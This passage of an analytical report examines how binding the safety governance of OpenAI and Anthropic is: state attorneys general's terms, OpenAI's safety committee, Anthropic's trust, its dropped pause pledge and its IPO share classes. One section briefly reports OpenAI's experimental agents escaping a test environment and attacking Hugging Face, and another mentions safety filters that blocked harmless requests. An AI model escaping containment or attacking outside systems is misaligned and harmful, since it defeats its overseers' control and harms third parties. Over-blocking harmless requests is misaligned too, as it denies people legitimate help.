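Under the old structure, the nonprofit controlled the business directly. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation should "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care and education. It would own shares in the corporation but have no more say than any other minority shareholder.

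Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned conversion. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Consumer advocates objected to the price as well as the loss of control. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen argued that a buyer should pay extra for control of a company, and put that premium at $30 billion or more for OpenAI, according to The Markup (2025). Press reports in January 2025 valued the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. On Weissman's estimate, that stake would have compensated the nonprofit for giving up control but not for its claim on future profits.

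In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees, wrote to both attorneys general to oppose the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Jennings attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. She has an interest in claiming credit, but her account is plausible because the attorneys general, unlike the advocates, could endanger SoftBank's funding.

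OpenAI's management may have had another reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. The Financial Times reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to block a takeover by Elon Musk. Such powers protect sitting directors from hostile investors whether or not the directors care about the mission. This motive could explain why OpenAI conceded on the appointment of directors, but it doesn't explain the safety terms.

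The announcement left most of the details open. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan might be a step in the right direction but that OpenAI had published too little to judge it. In a 15 May letter to Bonta about a separate petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying fully with the law. Negotiations continued until late October.

OpenAI's board had already defined the Safety and Security Committee's authority in a written resolution of 15 September 2024, and the California agreement refers to that resolution by date. The attorneys general therefore did not have to create a safety body during those months and could concentrate on making the existing one hard to remove. This fits Kingdon's observation that a policy window favours proposals that already exist.

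### Who owns the new company

The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported this figure and critics' doubts about the deal. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025), which left about 47% for employees and other investors. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the company was worth $500 billion.

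The coalition Not For Private Gain estimated in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the stake under discussion in January was between 9% and 19%. The nonprofit thus received a larger stake than first planned, but it lost its right to all profits above the cap. In partial exchange, it received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of those shares nor the details of the old caps, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair. The coalition worries that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer fast growth when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

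### The safety terms

The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its terms in a memorandum of understanding signed with the nonprofit on 27 October. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, with largely the same conditions. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in all.

Under the most unusual term, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation normally weigh profit too. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would cost a billion dollars would therefore break a rule in the company's certificate of incorporation. The corporation can't amend that part of the certificate without the nonprofit's written approval, and removing the rule would also contradict what OpenAI told California.

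The duty is hard to apply, partly because someone must first decide whether a decision concerns safety. Not For Private Gain criticizes the lack of explicit coverage of lobbying, for example. The mission is also broad enough that a director could sincerely argue that an early release helps humanity by spreading useful tools or by keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival.

The Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit rather than the corporation it oversees, and a contract between the two gives it "an effective approval right" over safety and security matters. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee would therefore keep its power to block a release even if management loosened the Preparedness Framework.

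The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the corporation. Zico Kolter remained chair. He can attend all meetings of the corporation's board and must receive the information its directors regularly get, and any other safety information they receive.

The memorandum does not require the committee to halt a release in any particular circumstances, and OpenAI has not published the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority. The nonprofit must give California advance notice of material changes to that authority, which implies that some changes are allowed. But abolishing the power to halt a release would be a clear breach, because the nonprofit agreed that the committee "will continue to have" it.

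A special class of shares, called Class N, gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

If every ordinary share carries one vote, this removal power was weak at the start. The nonprofit held 26%, so the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their own votes to reach two-thirds, which was impossible without Microsoft. The nonprofit can appoint directors for as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares.

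California also obtained rights to information. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change. Senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The corporation must publish a report on its mission at least annually. Delaware also requires advance notice of significant changes in governance.

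Notice is weaker than a veto because the nonprofit may go ahead after three weeks unless a court stops it. The official can use that time to object, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit.

Both attorneys general also had OpenAI apply its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, to the new corporation. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but pointed out that the promise does not legally bind the corporation because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

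### Taking OpenAI to court

Either side can take a dispute over California's memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI's management therefore cannot drop it alone, whereas Google dropped the weapons and surveillance pledges from its AI Principles on its own. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the attorneys general used temporary leverage to obtain a lasting share of power. DeepMind's founders sought such a share only after they had sold their company.

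The memorandum does not specify fines. A court could order OpenAI to comply, but the penalty for a breach is uncertain. Bonta's decision not to object also depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and he reserved all his rights. If the information proved false, he could in principle challenge the restructuring. That threat is severe but not very credible, because undoing the deal would hurt thousands of employees and investors who had done nothing wrong.

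California's agreement is only with the nonprofit, which promised that the corporation would carry out several duties. To enforce those duties, California would probably have to press the nonprofit's directors to use their contracts, approval rights and appointments against the business. This works best if the directors are willing to confront the people who run the business.

The attorneys general can also act against the nonprofit's directors under ordinary charity law. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This motive would be hard to prove because courts usually defer to directors who can show that they considered a decision properly. The coalition therefore wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasoning when it made each important decision.

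### The dispute over overlapping boards

Supporters of the deal could point out that no earlier promise in the industry had combined a power to stop releases, a duty that excludes considerations of profit, and two public officials able to sue. US senator Chris Coons of Delaware welcomed the deal because it kept a nonprofit in control (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Not For Private Gain considered the restructuring as a whole contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but still called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

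The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Weissman thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had argued that the whole organisation had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Weissman's claim is too strong, because the directors tried to impose their judgement that month by dismissing Altman. But staff and Microsoft reversed the decision within days, which supports his larger point that formal control may not be enough.

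The critics' most specific objection is that the two boards consist of nearly the same people. When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the corporation's board. Every other member of his committee therefore owed duties to both organizations. If the shared directors are mainly loyal to the business, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the corporation's directors means little, because they would be supervising themselves.

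The directors' duty to consider only the mission on safety questions partly answers this objection. A person who sits on both boards has the same legal duty in each seat on those questions, so there is no formal conflict. The conflict remains for other decisions, such as how quickly to expand or how much to spend on lobbying. Habits and friendships also carry over from one board to the other, and a director who spends most meetings on growth may find it hard to ignore growth when a safety question comes up. The memorandum requires yearly training on these duties, with the corporation's own compliance chief as one of the trainers.

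Both attorneys general required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October 2026, calls this the bare minimum, with nine of the 11 directors still on both boards. Two finance executives had joined both boards in July. However, Not For Private Gain had asked for a new independent director with relevant expertise. Christiano fits that description well, and his appointment clearly met one of the attorneys general's terms.

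*OpenAI Report Card* also objects that directors have outside business ties to OpenAI. Board chair Bret Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. California required that a majority of the corporation's directors be independent, but the board itself decides who counts as independent.

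Contrary to the same review, the memorandum does not require the nonprofit to staff and fund the Safety and Security Committee properly. This is one of the memorandum's more serious gaps, because a few part-time directors have to oversee a company with thousands of employees. It also does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team, so OpenAI could dissolve its Preparedness team in 2026 without obviously breaking the agreement.

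### Musk's lawsuit and enforcement by private parties

Musk, who had helped fund OpenAI, was already suing it over its charitable purpose when the attorneys general made their deal. Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to continue and said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". He had a legal point, since the memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected.

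The jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. Such time limits generally start when a person knew, or should have known, about the harm. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk first sued in 2024.

The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its charitable promises or whether the restructuring was lawful, and it doesn't prevent someone else from suing over a more recent act. It shows how easily a private case can fail before it reaches the main question, even though Musk had exceptional wealth, had donated to OpenAI and could draw on years of internal emails. Most members of the public could not bring such a case at all, because courts rarely let people sue over a charity's conduct unless they have a special connection to it.

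The memorandum itself will also be hard for private parties to use, because its terms apply only to the nonprofit and the attorney general. An OpenAI user or a worried researcher could not sue under it and would have to persuade an official to act. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor with other priorities could leave the terms unenforced without cancelling them.

A private plaintiff may also have mixed motives. As a competitor, Musk would have gained from a court order that weakened OpenAI even if it made no one safer. An attorney general has political ambitions but does not compete with OpenAI, which is a reason to prefer public enforcement even if it is less certain.

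### What the attorneys general did in 2026

The terms got their first serious test after experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had followed with its own investigative subpoena.

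On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) described the suit as sweeping.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances rather than on the memorandum. Those laws apply whether or not a company has signed an agreement. The complaint names both the nonprofit and the corporation as defendants.

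The choice makes legal sense. The unfair-practices law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum lacks. The memorandum also deals mostly with who holds power inside OpenAI, so to win under it, Bonta might have to prove that the committee or the directors had neglected a duty. Under the other laws, he can focus on the attack and on what OpenAI had told the public about its safeguards.

The complaint also suggests that the information terms have not worked well. Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute this, and a company facing a lawsuit has reason to be careful about what it hands over. But the memorandum entitled the office to regular meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. If these had given the office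 a clear view of how OpenAI tested its models, it would have had less need for subpoenas.

The agreement may have helped both offices to investigate within weeks of the attack, because it had given them about nine months of contact with OpenAI's senior staff and some familiarity with the company's structure. But officials in states with no such agreement were also pursuing OpenAI. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that in June, 42 state attorneys general had begun an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection.

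### What a public offering would change

That investigation became public five days after OpenAI disclosed a confidential filing for a public offering, at a reported value of up to $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. An offering would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The Class N shares would still carry the right to appoint directors, and the nonprofit would have to approve most new shares that carry a vote in director elections. The 21-day notice rule doesn't mention public offerings, so it would apply only if the sale also changed control, the mission or the Class N rights.

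The nonprofit's 26% stake would shrink as the corporation issued new shares. If it fell to 20%, the other shareholders would need about 83% of their own votes to remove a director, down from 90% but still a high barrier. Pressure from the share price would probably matter more, because halting a release could cut the company's value by billions in a day, and employees would see the loss in their own accounts. The committee would keep the same power, but using it would be more costly and more public.

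Listing would also give private parties a new way to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation can sue over its directors' duties to the public purpose only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares, which is $10 billion worth at a valuation of $500 billion. For a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million worth, which a determined advocacy group could afford. Such a group might sue over the duty to consider only the mission on safety questions. It would have to overcome the courts' deference to directors but would not need an attorney general's help.

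Securities law would add another check, since a listed company must disclose serious risks and can be sued for misleading investors. These rules protect investors who lose money, so a safety failure that harms outsiders without affecting the share price might not trigger them.

The attorneys general have some new leverage until the shares are sold, because buyers dislike unresolved government lawsuits. In a settlement, Bonta could ask for money or a promise of better behaviour. He could also seek what the 2025 terms left out, such as paid staff for the committee or a right to inspect test records. These would remain useful after the sale.

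### The five questions

| Question | Mission-only duty on safety | Committee's power to halt a release | Nonprofit's right to appoint directors | Notice and reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | Both attorneys general, the nonprofit, and shareholders with a large enough holding | The committee; the attorneys general if OpenAI removes or ignores the power | The nonprofit; the attorneys general if its directors neglect their duties | The attorneys general |
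| Who can change it? | The corporation with the nonprofit's approval, though removal would breach the terms | The nonprofit can adjust the committee's authority after notice, but not abolish this power | The nonprofit can give up its shares; California gets notice of a change of control | OpenAI and the attorney general together |
| Can outsiders see whether OpenAI keeps it? | Rarely; directors' reasons are private | In part; the defining resolution is unpublished | Yes | Annual reports are public, meetings are not |
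| What does a breach cost? | A lawsuit, with no fixed penalty | A lawsuit, and possibly a challenge to the restructuring | The same | A lawsuit and worse relations with the officials |
| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | Unknown | No publicly known halt of a release | OpenAI added a second separate director on time, at little cost | Doubtful, if Bonta's complaint is accurate |

These terms are formally binding, more so than anything Google or OpenAI had promised before, because OpenAI's management cannot rewrite them alone and officials who have already sued the company can enforce them. The committee's power to halt a release is the most valuable term and the hardest to judge, because it depends on a few directors being willing to use it against colleagues, and most of those directors serve with these colleagues on a second board.

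## Anthropic: safeguards set at the founding and tested in 2026

OpenAI accepted its strongest safety terms because two attorneys general could have blocked its conversion. Nobody had comparable power over Anthropic. Its founders chose most of its safeguards themselves, first when they set up the company and again when they sold shares to the public, and both times they had unusual freedom to write the rules.

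### The exit from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned at the end of 2020. Several colleagues left too, including his sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy. In early 2021 they founded Anthropic to build large AI models. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it made more sense to leave with people he trusted and pursue their own.

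A split in a coalition often gives reformers an opening, and Amodei's group used theirs to write rules for a new company. It had no old policies, and no customers or public shareholders to object. Later investors could accept the structure or put their money elsewhere. Promising caution also put little revenue at risk, because the company had no product.

The founders made Anthropic a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, states its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Public benefit status mostly protects directors who want to put something ahead of profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors had to sell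 even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

Anthropic did not think this status was enough. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors to balance the public interest against profit but makes them accountable only to shareholders. A director who ignored the public purpose would keep the seat as long as investors were satisfied. The company therefore wanted someone other than investors to choose the directors.

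### How the trust came to elect a majority

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which earns no profits but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. The trust has five seats, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no say in choosing them. The founders helped choose the first group. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He also described the design as a gamble on the character of five people.

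Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan for the trust, under which the trustees would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets. The trustees were due to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but their first known choice, the technology executive Jay Kreps, did not join the board until May 2024.

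The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust could fill four of them. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis. They had already appointed Kreps, Netflix cofounder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, so their appointees now held a majority of the board for the first time.

Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) concludes from the company's certificate of incorporation that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules then in force. Amodei and the other two stockholder-elected directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's appointees by voting together. Kreps's seat was still empty in late October, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report.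 The trustees could have filled it themselves, but they went five months without the majority that the structure was designed to give them.

### Who the trustees are and what they can stop

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. He is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. In late 2026 one seat was empty, and the other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October.

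Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticizes AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The appointments support this view. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher among the first trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. None of the current trustees has made a career of studying how AI systems fail. They may still judge directors well, which is their main task, and experience with central banks or armies could help them stand up to a government.

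Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trustees act through directors. Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and their directors can then vote against the step. The trustees themselves cannot veto a model's release. Frazier could not find an explicit rule in the prospectus that gives even the board the final say on a release, a power that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has in writing.

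### By what vote the trust can be changed

Stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities agree. The trust's designers called this a failsafe that protects investors from the trustees. A 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that nobody could assess the failsafe without knowing the size of those supermajorities, which Anthropic had not published. If Amazon and Google held enough votes, a few investors might be able to remove the trust whenever it got in their way.

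Two years later, weeks before the company went public, outsiders still could not read the trust agreement. The certificate of incorporation was public, and loops found that it allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. So any way to overrule the trustees had to be in the private trust agreement. Loops also found references to a private voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can appoint.

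Even so, management can't remove the trust alone, and anyone who tried would have to persuade many stockholders, probably in public. Anthropic's best-known safety promise had no such protection.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. For each level, the policy listed the capabilities that would place a model there and the safeguards Anthropic needed to have ready. Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its models became dangerous faster than it could build the safeguards.

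*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about whether a publicly listed Anthropic could ever stop, notes that the company was worth about $4 billion at the time. It also cites a longtime critic who heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could change the policy whenever it liked, as long as it consulted the trust first.

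The board did so several times. A second version, in October 2024, gave the company more discretion over which safeguards a capability required. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the next level's security standard so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders.

That release is the best evidence that the policy affected decisions. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the stricter level as a precaution. The new filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. But the release went ahead, and the company had a commercial interest in avoiding a disaster regardless of the policy.

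The third version, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now promised a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside review of some of those reports. It separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

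Anthropic mainly argued that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The company added that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had also not produced the rules the company had hoped for, and some planned safeguards, such as protection against the best state hackers, were beyond what one company could achieve.

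Critics answered that Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. They said the difference now was that keeping the pledge was close to requiring a sacrifice. They also objected that the new promise to delay depends on two judgements that Anthropic makes itself.

Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would do little to slow the field. A strict pause rule also gives a company a reason to design tests that its models will pass, and it may be more honest in regular reports. But Anthropic knew about both problems when it made the promise, and employees joined partly because of that promise. As far as is publicly known, the promise never stopped a training run.

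Stopping has become far more expensive. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company was briefly worth over $2 trillion, about 500 times its value in 2023. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and Anthropic would presumably owe much of that rent even if it stopped training models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as a signal to investors that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. If that reading is correct, any pause would have to come from joint agreements such as the White House accord of September 2026.

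Neither the trust nor any of its trustees is known to have objected to the change. The policy gave the trust only a right to be consulted, and its appointees did not become a majority of the board until two months later.

### The Pentagon's demand

In the same week that it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to drop two other commitments under far heavier pressure.

Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth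 gave Amodei a few days to accept the department's terms.

Amodei refused, though he did not object to military work in general. He argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control. He also argued that AI surveillance could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of any person's life, which existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what it may do, and that a private supplier should not add its own limits. That argument has some merit, because Amodei was not elected. But a supplier is normally free to decline a contract, and the Pentagon could buy from others.

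President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The label ended Anthropic's Pentagon business and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The contract was small, about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter. The greater danger was that contractors and other customers would stop using Claude altogether, and the company's finance chief told a court in March that the damage could reach billions of dollars that year. But the refusal was popular, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within days.

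Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

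Explaining the Washington court's reasoning, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. A developer can best enforce a limit on use by building it into the model. If the ability to do that counts as a security risk, other companies that want military customers have a reason not to build such limits.

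### Why the limits held and the pause did not

Anthropic dropped the pause because rivals would carry on regardless. Rivals also carried on with military work, where OpenAI, xAI and later Google all accepted broader terms. Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of some uses but did not deny the Pentagon a capable model. The company's leaders accepted the argument about rivals when they dropped the pause but rejected it for military work.

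The commercial consequences explain part of the difference. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, though the loss hurt, whereas a company that stopped training could fall behind within months and lose the income it needs to pay for its data centres. The limits were also easier to check than a pause. Hegseth publicly gave Amodei a deadline to remove specific restrictions from a contract, so everyone would have known if Amodei had given in. A pause would have depended on internal tests that the company interprets itself.

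No outsider made Anthropic keep the limits. Its management could have dropped them quickly, as Google's did in 2025, and nobody has reported that the trust played any part in the decision. Dropping them might have hurt the company by driving away staff who had joined because of its caution. Still, the dispute mostly tested the resolve of Amodei and his cofounders. Their refusal is a good sign of how they will behave, but it is weak evidence of how their successors would.

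### What the company offered public investors

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and the public version on 26 October. It sold shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, the first day of trading.

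A public offering can give investors a chance to demand more say in a company, since they may refuse to buy without it. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because of Anthropic's public purpose, particularly after the dispute with the Pentagon. The price showed little sign of such a discount, and demand was so strong that Anthropic could offer the public shares with almost no power over the company.

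| Class of stock | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on most other matters, including the other three directors | No |
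| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |

The founders' share was new. Before it became publicly known, InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* had told investors that Anthropic was not structured like a founder-controlled company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains the motive. Seven founders had split their stake roughly evenly, so each held a modest amount, and together they would have had limited say after the IPO.

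Each Anthropic founder held about 240 million ordinary shares, and a fund with 846.8 million shares owned about 5% of the company, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These figures imply a total of around 17 billion shares, so the seven founders owned roughly 10% of Anthropic, but they have 50.1% of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company. They would still have 50.1% of the vote, which new share issues cannot dilute.

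The seven are the Amodeis, Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Another cofounder, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If a majority can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the group. Several are still fairly young, so that could take decades. The trust's share has no end date, so the trust should then become the strongest single power in the company.

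### Whom the terms bind and whom they protect

The terms restrict ordinary shareholders most. They cannot win a general vote against united founders, force a sale or replace a director. These limits protect Anthropic from investors who might punish it for delaying a product. They also reduce the concern that Amazon and Google might vote the trust away, because the class of stock those companies hold has no ordinary votes.

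The protection against the founders themselves is weaker. On paper, the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei, much as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but the trust does not fully control one of those four seats. When the trustees fill it, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Without that seat, the trust is sure of only three directors out of seven, the same number as the founders. In a serious conflict between the trust and the founders, employees could end up deciding which side has a majority.

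Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff in effect overruled their board in November 2023 without a formal vote, so having a legal process may be an improvement. It lets trustees learn early whether staff would follow them, and it might keep them from making a move that would wreck the company. But employees own stock and tend to admire the founders who hired them, so they are most likely to support the trust if they have already lost confidence in the founders.

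As a result, the founders probably have more influence over the trust's future than any investor does. If their special share counts towards the supermajority needed to change the trust, no such change can pass without them, so the trust is safest while they approve of it. Both an investor who wants faster releases and a reformer who wants the trustees to be able to veto releases would have to persuade the founders first.

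Outsiders gained one new legal tool, because listed public benefit corporations have a lower threshold for shareholder lawsuits. Holders of at least $2 million of stock, about 24,000 shares at the offering price, can now sue over the company's public purpose. Such a suit would probably be hard to win. Experts told the Associated Press that the filing gives the company wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. Anthropic also has no counterpart to OpenAI's agreement with California. It began as a business and had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, so no official could bargain for the public when it sold its shares.

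### The five questions

| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it? | The trustees, through the directors they elect; courts, if someone denies them that right | The board; California's attorney general, if Anthropic breaks its own published text |
| Who can change it? | Large supermajorities of stockholders, without the trustees' consent; in practice probably not without the founders | The board, after consulting the trust |
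| Can outsiders see whether Anthropic keeps it? | In part; appointments are public, but the trustees' discussions are not | Increasingly; the company publishes risk reports, and the evaluator METR has had staff inside since October 2026 |
| What does a breach cost? | A lawsuit and a public fight over control | Departures, bad press and a state fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Has it held when keeping it was costly? | No known case of the trust overruling management | Stricter safeguards in 2025, at moderate cost; the pledge to pause did not survive |

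The trust meets the formal definition of a binding commitment because management cannot drop it alone, but it is still untested. Its appointees had a majority for about a month in the spring of 2026, and there is no public sign that they used it against the founders' wishes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned, with reference to OpenAI, that the actual distribution of power in an AI company may differ from the formal one.

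The pledge to pause was cosmetic by the definition used here, because the board withdrew it before it could change an expensive decision. The rest of the policy had more effect, and the safeguards of 2025 were real. But the board can still rewrite any part of the policy, so its future depends on who sits on the board. The trustees could make the next revision harder to pass than the last by filling their own empty seat with someone who knows how these models are tested.

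## xAI: repeated Grok incidents under a controlling founder

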